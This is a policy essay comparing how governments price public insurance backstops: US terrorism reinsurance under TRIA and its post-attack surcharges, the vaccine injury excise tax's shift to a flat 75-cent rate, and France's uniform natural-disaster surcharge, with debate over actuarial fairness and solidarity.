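TRIA applies to most commercial property and liability insurance, including workers' compensation. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, but customers can decline it, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026).

The Treasury pays only if its secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism. The attack must be violent or dangerous, and the attackers must have meant to coerce the public or influence the government. No court can review the decision. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* cites a 2025 GAO report that found many cyberattacks might not meet these tests.

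The House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), a committee report that reprints the law, gives the current terms:

- **Certification minimum:** the attack must cause more than $5 million of insured losses.
- **Program trigger:** the Treasury pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year.
- **Deductible:** each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the covered lines the year before.
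- **Federal share:** the Treasury pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible.
- **Cap:** once insured losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

Suppose a bombing in downtown Chicago causes $12 billion of insured losses, which fall on two insurers.

| | Larger insurer | Smaller insurer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
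| Covered premiums last year | $20 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Losses from the attack | $9 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Deductible | $4 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Insurer's 20% of the rest | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Treasury's 80% of the rest | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.6 billion |

The insurers pay $6.4 billion and the Treasury pays $5.6 billion.

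### How the Treasury gets its money back

Recoupment is the recovery of public money through surcharges on policyholders. The amount the Treasury must recover depends on the industry retention, which is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, or total losses if those are smaller. The Treasury must collect 140% of the amount by which the retention exceeds what insurers themselves paid.

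If combined deductibles average $50 billion, which implies about $250 billion of covered premiums a year, the $12 billion of Chicago losses is below that average, so the retention is the full $12 billion. Subtracting the insurers' $6.4 billion leaves $5.6 billion, which is the entire federal outlay. For an attack in 2026, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of that outlay, or $7.84 billion, by the end of September 2029.

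The government would raise the money through a surcharge on commercial policies, set as a percentage of each policy's premium. Raising $7.84 billion from $250 billion of premiums would take a surcharge of about 3.1% for one year. A machine shop in a small Nebraska town that pays $40,000 a year for insurance would owe about $1,250 for the attack on Chicago, even if it had declined terrorism cover.

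The cross-subsidy could be large. If ten city centers faced 80% of the terrorism risk but bought only 20% of the country's commercial insurance, their businesses would pay about $1.6 billion of the surcharge and everyone else would pay about $6.3 billion. The surcharge varies between businesses, but mostly with risks unrelated to terrorism. A sawmill with a high fire premium would pay more than an office with a low one, although terrorists are no more likely to attack the sawmill.

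Congress requires the Treasury to consider rural areas' lower exposure and any "resulting cross-subsidization" when it sets the surcharge. But the Treasury must also consider the effect on rents and insurance costs in city centers, which is a reason to charge cities less. Any discount for one group means a higher surcharge for the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once had a similar power to charge safer reactors less and apparently never used it.

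A much bigger attack could cost policyholders a smaller share. Suppose losses reach $80 billion, of which insurers pay $35 billion and the Treasury $45 billion. In that case the retention is $50 billion, so the Treasury has to recover only 140% of $15 billion, or $21 billion. It may recover the remaining $24 billion through a further surcharge of at most 3% of premiums a year, or it can decide that the economy is too weak and leave that amount to taxpayers. If insurers' payments reached $50 billion, the Treasury would not have to recover anything.

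### Why Congress charged nothing in 2002

Before September 11, 2001, insurers generally covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks cost them about $45 billion, and they realized they lacked the data to price coverage for another attack. Many then excluded terrorism from new policies or charged far more for it.

Property owners often could not get loans for buildings without terrorism cover. In a letter included in Congressional Record (2026), the insurance market Lloyd's describes this as the problem Congress meant to solve. House members recalled in the same debate that rebuilding in New York had stalled. President Bush pressed for a bill by pointing to delayed projects and lost jobs in construction. Developers, lenders, hotel owners and other businesses formed the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which lobbied for the law alongside insurers.

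In the fall of 2001, the insurance industry first proposed a jointly owned reinsurance company that would collect premiums from insurers and be backed by the government. It would have resembled Pool Re, which British insurers had set up in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. The White House proposed instead that the government share insurers' losses directly, which required neither a new company nor a schedule of rates.

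Congress also expected the program to be temporary, with an end date in 2005. The House wanted the industry to repay federal aid, the Senate did not, and they compromised on recoupment. They fought longest over limits on lawsuits after an attack, not over the price of the reinsurance.

Terrorism risk was hard to price because, although engineers could estimate what a truck bomb would do to a particular building, nobody could confidently estimate how often terrorists would set one off. But Pool Re charged in advance despite the same difficulty, with higher rates for central London than for the countryside. Those rates were partly guesswork, but they surely reflected the risk more accurately than a price of zero for every building in America. Ignorance of the risk therefore explains why Congress was reluctant to set a price in a hurry, but it explains less well why Congress still charged no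 upfront premium over the following 24 years.

### Four renewals and no premium

Congress renewed the program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It moved more of the cost to insurers and policyholders but never charged for the federal layer in advance.

| Law | Insurer deductible | Federal share | Program trigger | Mandatory recoupment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 7%, rising to 15% | 90% | $5 million | 100% |
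| 2005 | 17.5%, then 20% | 90%, then 85% | $50 million, then $100 million | 100% |
| 2007 | 20% | 85% | $100 million | 133% |
| 2015 | 20% | Falling to 80% | Rising to $200 million | 140% |
| 2019 | 20% | 80% | $200 million | 140% |

Congress came closest to a premium in the 2015 law, which ordered GAO to study charging insurers up front. GAO reported in 2017, and the 2019 renewal left the price at zero. In January 2026 Representative John Rose, a Tennessee Republican, proposed an amendment calling for another study, this time of an annual participation fee. The House Committee on Financial Services rejected it 49 to 2. The amendment would also have cut the federal share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and shortened the renewal from seven years to five, so the vote wasn't only about the fee. Hermann reads the result as a sign that the House has little interest in limiting taxpayers'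 exposure further.

One reason may be that the program looks profitable in the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2026 House bill would reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, probably because of the 140% rule. When an attack leads to mandatory recoupment, the government collects more than it paid out. A member of Congress who wants to save money therefore has no obvious reason to demand a premium as well.

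The program's beneficiaries are also much better organized than the people who would pay. Before the House vote in June 2026, supporters put seven letters into the Congressional Record, from mortgage lenders, realtors, building managers, Lloyd's, the US Chamber of Commerce, commercial real estate financiers, and a joint group of insurers and property companies. None came from anyone speaking for businesses in low-risk towns. Any charge to such a business would be small, uncertain and perhaps decades away, so it has even less reason to lobby than an Orlando driver who might have to pay for hurricane damage on the coast.

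The idea that legislators were protecting their own constituents is a less convincing explanation. The bill's sponsor, Mike Flood, represents part of Nebraska, whose businesses would probably pay more in surcharges than they would receive (although Nebraska also has a large insurance industry). The committee's chairman, French Hill of Arkansas, told the House that terrorism "does not respect geography" and listed Little Rock as a possible target alongside Los Angeles and New York. If that is true, everyone should share the cost equally, but insurers price terrorism coverage as though location matters.

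The House passed its bill by 373 to 15 (IA Magazine, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*), and the Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both would extend the program from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). For example, the House would raise the certification minimum to $10 million starting in 2029. The chambers are not arguing about an advance premium. Trade groups wanted one agreed bill by the end of 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end*).

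### Coverage and prices since 2002

The insurance broker Marsh found that about 27% of its larger clients bought terrorism cover in 2003, and roughly 60% did in most years from the mid-2000s on. Federal reinsurance probably contributed to the increase, but so did lenders' demands and falling prices as years passed without another attack on the scale of 2001.

The program's brief lapse at the end of 2014 is better evidence of how much insurers depend on it. Insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators in case Congress missed the deadline. When Congress missed it, the exclusions took effect automatically and made cover effectively unavailable, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The lapse lasted less than two weeks, so it shows how insurers react to a sudden withdrawal of the backstop but not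 what they would sell after a few years without one.

Jeffrey Brown and three co-authors studied how share prices in industries such as banking, construction, real estate and insurance responded to 13 events leading up to the 2002 law's passage. They reported in 2004 that the effect was mostly negative. For property insurers it was neutral at best, perhaps because the law gave them free reinsurance but took away their right to refuse to cover terrorism.

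Private insurers do vary their prices by location. After TRIA passed, the Insurance Services Office, which calculates advisory rates for insurers, sorted the country into three tiers. New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco were in the most expensive tier, five other large cities were in the middle, and the rest of the country was in the cheapest. But high rates raised concern that businesses would leave the most exposed cities, and after negotiations the organization filed lower rates for those cities, as the economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan described in 2004. Private insurers still charged more in New York than in Nebraska, but officials had pushed their prices partway toward a flat rate.

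### Do insurers still have enough at stake?

Defenders of the program argue that its large deductibles make an advance premium less important. In the Chicago example, insurers lose $6.4 billion of their own money, so they have reason to charge riskier buildings more and to ask about security. Suppose a downtown tower has an expected terrorism loss of $100,000 a year and a suburban office has one of $5,000. If insurers expect the Treasury to cover 40% of each loss, fair premiums for the part they keep are $60,000 and $3,000. The tower still pays 20 times as much as the office, so the free federal coverage works more like the discount on crop insurance than like a flat premium.

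This argument works well for small and medium attacks but less well for large ones. Once an insurer expects an attack on a district to exceed its deductible, each additional dollar of cover it sells there adds only 20 cents to its loss from that attack. If the larger insurer in the example had covered another $100 million tower that the bomb destroyed, it would have lost only $20 million more. The deductible also depends on an insurer's nationwide premiums, not on how much it has insured in one place. The Treasury paid 53% of the losses of the smaller insurer, which had more at risk in Chicago relative to its size, and 44% of the larger one's.

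Cheap coverage may also keep more people and buildings in places that terrorists want to attack. CBO sees a benefit, because businesses that cluster share ideas and become more productive. That is a reasonable case for subsidizing city centers, but it doesn't explain why a machine shop in Nebraska should pay for the subsidy.

There is little direct evidence on whether the free layer has made building owners less careful. Some precautions may be worth less to society than to the owner who takes them. In a 2005 paper, the economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani pointed out that guards and barriers at one building may send an attacker to the building next door. If so, subsidized insurance that discourages such spending could do some good. This argument doesn't apply to precautions that limit the damage without diverting the attacker, such as shatter-resistant glass and better evacuation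 plans.

The Treasury could price the federal layer by risk without building its own model of terrorism. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. TRIA also requires them to list the terrorism premium separately on each policy. The Treasury could charge a percentage of that premium in advance, or Congress could base the surcharge on it after an attack. Either way, the tower would pay far more than the machine shop. Insurers would then have a reason to lower the listed terrorism premium and charge more for fire cover instead, so the Treasury would have to check how they divided the total premium.

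## Vaccine injury compensation and the move to a flat tax

Congress charges for vaccine injuries in advance through a tax on each dose, although it has never charged insurers in advance for terrorism reinsurance. From 1988, the tax rates depended on how much harm officials expected each vaccine to cause. In 1997, Congress replaced those rates with a flat one. This is an unusually clear case of drift toward flat pricing, in an industry with only a handful of companies.

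### A fund in place of lawsuits

In the 1980s a growing number of families sued manufacturers over injuries they blamed on vaccines, especially DPT, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Some companies stopped making vaccines rather than risk the cost, and serious shortages followed, according to the *Statement on National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (1999) by Thomas Balbier, who directed the program Congress created in response.

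Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must seek payment from the government before they can sue the manufacturer. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (1999) describes the claims process. Claimants file with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims and don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine. If a listed injury appears soon enough after the shot, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. Awards cover lifetime care, lost wages, and pain and suffering, and the payment for a death is $250,000. Claimants who reject the court's decision can sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't sue over a vaccine's design.

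The manufacturer is not a party to the case and pays nothing toward that particular award. Instead, it pays an excise tax on every dose it sells, which works like an insurance premium.

### The rates of 1987

Merck, which made the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, asked for risk-based rates. One of its executives told a House subcommittee in 1986 that the tax should reflect differences in harmful reactions among vaccines, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. A bill introduced that year by Representative Henry Waxman of California included such rates, but the House tax committee had no time to review them. Congress therefore created the program in 1986 without the tax, which it passed in December 1987.

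The 1987 law charged $4.56 per dose for DPT, $4.44 for MMR, 29 cents for polio and 6 cents for DT, which lacks the pertussis component. Congress based these rates on the number of doses it expected and on scientific views of each vaccine's relative risk, according to *Performance of the United States Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (Thompson, Orenstein and Hinman, 2020). For example, if officials expected 10 million doses of a vaccine to lead to $45.6 million in claims, a tax of $4.56 per dose would cover them.

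Waxman's bill had proposed $1.56 for DPT, $1.52 for MMR and 10 cents for live polio vaccine. The 1987 rates for all three were about 2.9 times as high, so Congress seems to have kept the bill's estimates of relative risk and raised the total. But the bill had also proposed only 1 cent for inactivated polio vaccine, which can't cause polio, whereas the live vaccine very occasionally does. At 2.9 times the proposed rate, the tax on inactivated vaccine would have been about 3 cents, but the law set it at 29 cents, the same as for live vaccine.

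The tax therefore varied by disease, but was the same for safer and riskier vaccines against the same disease. FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* records that DTaP, a newer vaccine with a purified pertussis component and milder side effects, carried the same $4.56 tax as DPT. The tax lapsed at the end of 1992, and Congress kept all the old rates when it made the tax permanent in August 1993.

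### 75 cents per disease

The Taxpayer Relief Act of 1997 set the tax at 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. MMR prevents three, so its tax is $2.25. The table uses rates from the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of Tax Legislation Enacted in 1997* (1997) and from FindLaw.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose before | Tax per dose after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT or DTaP | $4.56 | $2.25 | Down $2.31 (51%) |
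| MMR | $4.44 | $2.25 | Down $2.19 (49%) |
| Rubella alone | $4.44 | $0.75 | Down $3.69 (83%) |
| Polio, live or inactivated | $0.29 | $0.75 | Up $0.46 (159%) |
| DT | $0.06 | $1.50 | Up $1.44 (to 25 times the old rate) |
| Hepatitis B, Hib, chickenpox | None | $0.75 | Newly taxed |

DPT had paid 76 times as much as DT, and now it paid one and a half times as much.

A child on the usual 1997 schedule received five doses of DPT or DTaP, two of MMR and four of polio vaccine. The tax on those doses fell from $32.84 to $18.75. Eight doses of the newly taxed vaccines added $6, for a total of $24.75. (Hib is a bacterium that can cause meningitis.)

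By then, the old rates did not track risk very accurately. On this schedule, they would have raised 69% of the tax on the three older vaccines from DPT, 27% from MMR and 4% from polio. By July 1997, 73% of all claims involved DPT, 14% MMR and 10% polio. Under the flat tax, the shares are 60%, 24% and 16%, only slightly further from the claims. The comparison is rough because most of those claims concerned vaccinations before October 1988 and were covered by general tax revenue. But it suggests that the flat tax did less to separate price from risk than the change in rates implies. DPT still brought in the most tax because children received it most often and it covered three diseases.

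### The reasons on record

In July 1995 the Clinton administration's secretary of health and human services, Donna Shalala, sent Congress a proposal for a flat tax of 51 cents per vaccine component. It would have halved the industry's payments and saved the government $46.8 million on vaccine purchases in fiscal 1996, according to Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments*. The administration proposed 51 cents again in its budget for fiscal 1998. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Reconciliation Act of 1997* (1997) recommended 84 cents, and the final law set the tax at 75 cents.

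Congress officially explained that it made the rate flat because medical researchers believed there was too little data to support "fine gradations" in estimates of harm from different vaccines, and because a single rate would be simpler.

The first reason is only partly convincing. The old tax had only four rates, and even rough data could show that DPT led to far more claims than DT. But many of those claims rested on doubtful science. The Institute of Medicine had studied 75 possible links between vaccines and injuries and found too little evidence to prove or disprove two-thirds of them. In 1995 and 1997 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed several conditions from the injury table, including a seizure disorder that had often led to awards after DPT. GAO found that 45% of all successful claims had been for conditions that HHS later removed. Past payouts were therefore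 a poor guide to future ones, and DPT's rate probably should have fallen, though not so close to DT's.

A better explanation for the rate on new vaccines is that Congress did not know their risks. According to FindLaw's summary, new vaccines, combination vaccines and changes to the vaccination schedule had all made risk harder to assess. The program could not cover a new vaccine until Congress taxed it, according to *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (1997), from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the HHS agency that runs the program. With risk-based rates, Congress would have had to set a tax for each new vaccine before anyone had filed a claim. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2000) reports that by December 1999, the program had decided only six of 285 claims involving the vaccines added since 1997 and had paid $600, for a lawyer's fees.

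A rotavirus vaccine shows how hard it would have been to set a rate based on risk. The compensation program began covering it in October 1998, and its manufacturer withdrew it a year later after reports that it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. A risk-based rate set in 1998 would probably have been too low.

The Senate committee told the Treasury to study, by September 1999, whether the evidence would support a tax that varied with each vaccine's medical risks. Congress has kept the flat rate since.

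### The surplus and the fear of stigma

By the end of fiscal 1998 the fund held $1.3 billion. It had received about $1.2 billion in tax since the program began but had spent only about $290 million. In fiscal 1998 it paid out just under $50 million, less than the $67 million it earned in interest, and collected another $116 million in tax, according to Balbier.

The surplus is a good reason for a lower tax, but not for a flat one. Congress could have halved every rate, charging $2.28 for DPT and 3 cents for DT. It could also have made the tax flat without cutting it, since about $1 per disease would have raised the same $32.84 per child once the new vaccines were included. The official explanation doesn't mention the surplus. The surplus probably made the change easier, because Congress could lower the two highest rates without raising the others very much.

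Budget rules may explain why the rate didn't fall further. Although the fund could use its money only for the program, the Treasury borrowed the surplus and spent it elsewhere. GAO calculated that if Congress had cut the tax in 1998 to match the program's costs, it would have had to raise other taxes or cut spending by up to $59 million.

Officials may also have wanted to avoid marking one vaccine as dangerous, much as bank regulators avoid exposing weak banks, though neither congressional explanation gives this reason. A parent might well have worried about a vaccine taxed at 76 times the rate of another. But the injury table already linked vaccines to injuries by name, so the tax rates would have added little to what the public could learn.

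### What a few manufacturers wanted

The manufacturers' recorded lobbying after 1997 was about the size of the tax. Some told GAO that the growing fund showed the tax was too high, and they supported bills to cut it. One such bill, introduced in February 1998 with 56 cosponsors, would have lowered the flat rate to 25 cents, according to ProPublica's page on the *Vaccinate America's Children Now Act*. It did not get past the House tax committee. Vaccine companies also had representatives on the commission that advises HHS on the program, alongside doctors, lawyers and parents of injured children, but the commission's role in making the tax flat is unclear.

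Manufacturers had little reason to fight over the flat rate, partly because the largest ones each sold several vaccines. Lederle made both DPT and live polio vaccine. If it supplied all of a child's doses of both, it saved $11.55 on the DPT and paid $1.84 more on the polio vaccine. The cross-subsidy between the two stayed inside the company, whereas a safe bank that subsidizes a risky one loses money to a competitor.

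Merck's position was more mixed because it saved $4.38 on a child's two doses of MMR but owed the new tax on its vaccines against hepatitis B, Hib and chickenpox. In return, it gained protection from most lawsuits over those vaccines. Merck had asked for a tax that reflected risk in 1986, so even when there are only a few companies, they may not all prefer a flat rate. Officials who wanted a simpler tax seem to have been the main cause of the drift in this case, and no company seems to have lost enough to resist.

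### Whether the flat rate weakened incentives

The move to a flat tax may have done little harm, because the old tax gave manufacturers almost no reason to design safer vaccines. A company that replaced DPT with DTaP still paid $4.56, and inactivated polio vaccine got no discount. The country switched to both safer vaccines anyway because health officials recommended them. The older pertussis and polio vaccines had accounted for 88% of the fund's injury payments through 1999, so the switch made the risks of the remaining vaccines more alike.

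Manufacturers also passed the tax on to buyers, including state governments, according to *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* (1997), an article by the American Academy of Pediatrics' Washington office. The federal government bought nearly half of all vaccines. A company that can add the whole tax to its price has less reason to make its vaccine safer. But a safer vaccine with a lower tax could still have sold for less than a competitor's, so some incentive would have remained.

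The old rates could have encouraged bad choices. They made DPT $4.50 more expensive than DT, but a doctor who chose DT to save money would have left the child unprotected against whooping cough. Charging more to insure a risky bank or a house beside a river discourages a risk that society wants to reduce, whereas a higher tax on a vaccine can discourage people from taking a small risk that protects them and others from a much larger one.

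A better risk-based tax would have charged less for safer vaccines than for riskier ones against the same disease. Waxman's bill did this for polio, but even at the higher 1987 rates the discount would have been only 26 cents on a dose that cost several dollars. The 1997 law therefore gave up the chance to create a useful incentive more than it removed an existing one. That chance mattered because the fund had replaced most of the lawsuits that would have made companies pay for unsafe designs. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee's *Vaccine Safety* (1996) suggested paying for safety more directly, with an extra 5 cents per component for research, but Congress never adopted the proposal.

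### The same rate after three decades

The tax stayed flat as evidence accumulated, which suggests that missing data was not the main obstacle to returning to separate rates. By November 2019 the program had decided more than 18,300 claims and paid about $4.2 billion, and it published monthly figures for each vaccine. The tax was still 75 cents, and inflation had reduced its real value. Even so, the fund had grown to more than $3.8 billion, largely because the program covered more vaccines.

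Thompson and colleagues show how much the risks had changed. Flu vaccine, which the program has covered since 2005, accounted for over 40% of the doses distributed from 2006 to 2017 and more than 67% of the claims pending in 2019. Many of those claims were for shoulder injuries, which can happen when someone injects a vaccine in the wrong place. That risk depends on whether and how a vaccine is injected, not on how many diseases it prevents. Yet the tax on MMR is three times the tax on a flu shot, and the tax on rotavirus vaccine, which babies swallow, is 75 cents, the same as for a flu shot.

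In 2025 the rate was still 75 cents, although Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called the program broken that July and promised to fix it. COVID-19 vaccines could join the program only if Congress taxed them and HHS added them to the injury table, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*. HHS can change the table by regulation, but only Congress can change the tax. If HHS added a common condition to the table for one vaccine, the fund could owe far more for that vaccine while its manufacturer kept paying the same rate.

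## France's flat disaster surcharge and the fairness argument

Congress gave practical reasons for its flat vaccine tax, but French governments defend flat pricing on moral grounds, as a matter of national solidarity. Since 1982, France has financed natural disaster insurance with a surcharge set at the same percentage rate nationwide. The scheme isn't an example of drift, because the rate was flat from the start, but it is useful for examining whether fairness requires a flat price, and for whom.

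### One rate for the whole country

Before 1982, French insurers offered little cover against floods and some other natural hazards. A July 1982 law made disaster cover a compulsory part of property insurance. The surcharge that pays for it is now 20% of the premium on homes and business property, according to *L'assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. A household that pays €300 for home insurance pays another €60 for disaster cover.

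The scheme mainly covers floods, cyclones in the overseas territories and, since 1989, damage from clay soils that shrink during droughts and crack the houses above them. Insurers pay only after the government has declared a natural disaster in the municipality. The event must generally be severe enough to occur no more than once every ten years on average.

Insurers can pass much of the risk to CCR, a state-owned reinsurance company. CCR covers half of an insurer's disaster losses, plus everything above a set threshold on the other half. If CCR's losses exceed 90% of its reserves, the state pays without limit. CCR pays the state 10.8% of its premiums for this guarantee, whereas American insurers pay nothing in advance for terrorism reinsurance. CCR has needed the guarantee only once, for €400 million after two storms in 1999.

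The Cour des comptes connects the scheme to the preamble of France's 1946 constitution, which proclaims "the solidarity and equality" of all French people in bearing the costs of national disasters. CCR's *Rapport au Ministre de l'Économie* also names solidarity as a founding principle and explains that everyone contributes regardless of their exposure.

Low-risk owners rarely leave the pool, because they would have to give up their fire and theft cover too. Tenants and apartment owners must have home insurance. Owners of houses can go without it, but 97% of households in mainland France are insured.

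The surcharge can still vary with risk because it is a flat percentage of a premium that insurers set themselves. Insurers increasingly use models that estimate risk at each address, according to the government's planning commission (HCSP, 2025). If an insurer raises a riverside home's basic premium from €300 to €450, the 20% surcharge rises from €60 to €90.

### The increase of 2025

The surcharge rate was 12% for about 25 years. Then droughts became more frequent, and damage from shrinking clay averaged €1.35 billion a year over a recent five-year period, about twice the average since 1989. From 2016 to 2024 the scheme had €119 of claims for every €100 of surcharges, and CCR used up the reserve it kept for bad years.

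On January 1, 2025, the government raised the rate to 20% for homes and businesses. It also raised the rate for the theft and fire part of car insurance from 6% to 9%. The average household was expected to pay about €40 a year, up from €25. The new rate was meant to cover losses in today's climate, but CCR expects annual losses to grow by 47% to 85% by 2050.

France raised everyone's rate by two-thirds even though it had the information to charge more where the risk was higher. Drought was the main cause of the deficit, and France has a national map of the clay soils that crack houses. The government could have asked the owners of houses on those soils to pay more, but people in apartment blocks on solid rock had the same percentage increase.

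### Proposals to charge some owners more

CCR wants to study a way of reviewing the surcharge by type of risk. This could show how much of the rate covers drought and how much covers floods, but it would not by itself make homeowners on clay pay more than those on rock.

Another proposal is to link deductibles to inflation. Homeowners now pay the first €1,520 of clay damage and up to €380 for other disasters, and the €380 has not changed in more than 25 years. Even when everyone has the same deductible, people at higher risk pay more over time because they pay it more often. With a €2,000 deductible, the owner of a house that floods every 20 years would pay an average of €100 a year, while the owner of one that floods every 200 years would pay €10. The drawback is that owners would have to find the €2,000 just after a flood.

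The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, passed the *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître une politique nationale d'adaptation* (2026) on April 8, 2026. The bill would partly end the uniform rate by letting insurers charge a higher surcharge, up to a ceiling, on second homes and on business property insured for more than €20 million, if official risk plans place the property in a danger zone. Owners who refused to make protective repairs after a disaster would face a higher deductible. The bill then went to the Senate.

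The normal rate would remain the minimum, so owners in safe places would get no discount. The Assemblée nationale committee that examined the bill wanted to keep solidarity for main homes and small firms. It argued that owners of second homes and very valuable business property should take responsibility for staying in dangerous areas.

Second homes caused the most trouble, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026) shows. Sophie Ricourt Vaginay, who represents a mountain district, told the chamber that 67% of homes above 1,500 meters are second homes. She said many of their owners were born there, inherited the property or put their life savings into it, and had no say in whether their area was classed as dangerous. The deputies took second homes out of the clause, then put them back the same night by adopting *Amendement n° 1 (Rect)* from the bill's sponsor, Barusseau (2026).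 The US Congress had also spared main homes but not second homes when it reversed its flood insurance increases in 2014.

### Two ideas of a fair price

Ricourt Vaginay's objection depends on the principle that people should not pay more for a risk they did not choose. The opposing principle, actuarial fairness, holds that each person should pay for the risk they bring to the pool, though a premium that matches the expected loss can still be unjust. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the term "actuarial fairness" to a 1963 article by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

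One argument for actuarial fairness is that nobody should have to bear costs that result from other people's actions. But *Better Together?* (2021) points out that actuarial fairness takes no account of whether people are responsible for their risk. Under actuarial pricing, a family that inherited a house on clay pays the same as a speculator who built next door after checking the soil map. The argument justifies charging the speculator for the added risk, but not the family.

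The sociologists Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko distinguish chance, risk and income solidarity. In chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as they do in all insurance. In risk solidarity, low-risk people subsidize high-risk people, and in income solidarity, the better-off subsidize the poor. France's uniform rate is risk solidarity. Owners of expensive homes pay larger surcharges, which can look like income solidarity, but they also have more to lose in a flood.

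Philosophers have argued about where to draw the line between chosen and unchosen risk. Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality? Part 2*, distinguished "option luck", the result of a deliberate gamble, from "brute luck", which doesn't result from such a gamble. On his view, justice requires some compensation for bad brute luck but generally not for a lost gamble. In *Equal Justice* (1991), Eric Rakowski applied a similar distinction to disasters, arguing that someone who builds on a floodplain in a large country has chosen the risk because safer places are available.

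In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson objected that this would deny help to citizens across whole regions. She has a point, since a country needs people to work in its ports and farm its river valleys, and they have to live nearby. HCSP adds that some owners can't leave because their exposed homes have lost value, and that poorer tenants often can't afford to move.

Choice is therefore a matter of degree, but it can still help set prices. The date of a decision often shows how much the person knew. Britain's Flood Re, a reinsurance pool that holds down flood premiums for households, excludes homes built since 2009, whose builders had fair warning. The French bill uses a cruder test, the type of property. It would treat an inherited chalet as a choice, but not a main home built on a floodplain last year.

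The solidarity argument for a flat surcharge is most persuasive when the danger to a house changes after the owner has bought it. Some American flood policyholders face this reclassification risk too. An update to France's clay map due in July 2026 was to raise the number of houses in zones of medium or high exposure from 10.4 million to 12.1 million, and most owners of the added houses could not have known about the danger when they bought.

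### Which data make a price fair?

Another problem with actuarial fairness is that the fair premium depends on what the insurer knows. Suppose a village has ten houses. The five by the river each have expected losses of €800 a year, and the five uphill each have expected losses of €200. An insurer with data only for the village would charge all ten €500. With data for each address, it would charge the riverside houses €800 and the uphill houses €200. If it then learned which riverside owners had installed flood barriers, it would split the €800 group too.

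Each of these prices is actuarially fair because it equals the expected loss, given the data. Even France's single rate could be actuarially fair if the insurer knew nothing about where anyone lived. With perfect foresight, each person's premium would equal their loss for the next year, and insurance would be pointless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* concludes that actuarial fairness can't determine whether a personalized price is fair.

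Competition usually decides which data private insurers use, but a state that makes cover compulsory needs another reason to use or ignore a fact about someone. A sensible test is whether the person can do anything about that fact. By that test, an insurer should take account of flood barriers and the location of a house that hasn't been built yet. There is a much weaker case for charging a longtime resident more because of where their house is.

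### Who subsidizes whom

A flat rate can hurt the vulnerable people whom solidarity seems meant to help. If a nurse owns a small apartment on a hill and a retired executive owns a villa on the coast, charging both the same rate can make the nurse subsidize the executive's higher disaster risk.

| | Nurse's apartment | Executive's villa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premium | €250 | €1,500 |
| 20% disaster surcharge | €50 | €300 |
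| Expected disaster loss | €10 | €700 |
| Difference | Overpays by €40 | Underpays by €400 |

It would take ten nurses to subsidize one villa. The percentage surcharge makes the executive pay six times as much as the nurse, but the expected loss on the executive's villa is 70 times as high as the nurse's.

Some of the real transfers go to poorer places. France's overseas territories have accounted for 10% of the scheme's losses in recent decades but only 2% of its surcharges. CCR estimates that without the scheme, home insurance with disaster cover would cost ten times as much in the French Caribbean. But on average only 55% of overseas households have home insurance, and in Mayotte, the poorest territory, an official estimate put the share at 6%. Households without a policy get nothing from the subsidy. One of HCSP's proposals, income-based help with premiums, would reach the poor more directly.

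A flat rate also makes it cheaper to build in dangerous places. The number of homes in France's coastal municipalities grew by 45% between 1990 and 2019, eight percentage points more than in the country as a whole. The surcharge was probably a small part of the reason. If the villa in the example is worth €600,000, its annual subsidy of €400 is less than 0.1% of its value, and many people would pay far more than that for a view of the sea.

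France relies mainly on planning rules to limit such building. CCR estimates that official flood plans, which ban or restrict construction in risky zones, cut the frequency of claims there by 40%. But in 2023 these plans covered only 74% of people living in potentially floodable areas, and more than half of them were over ten years old.

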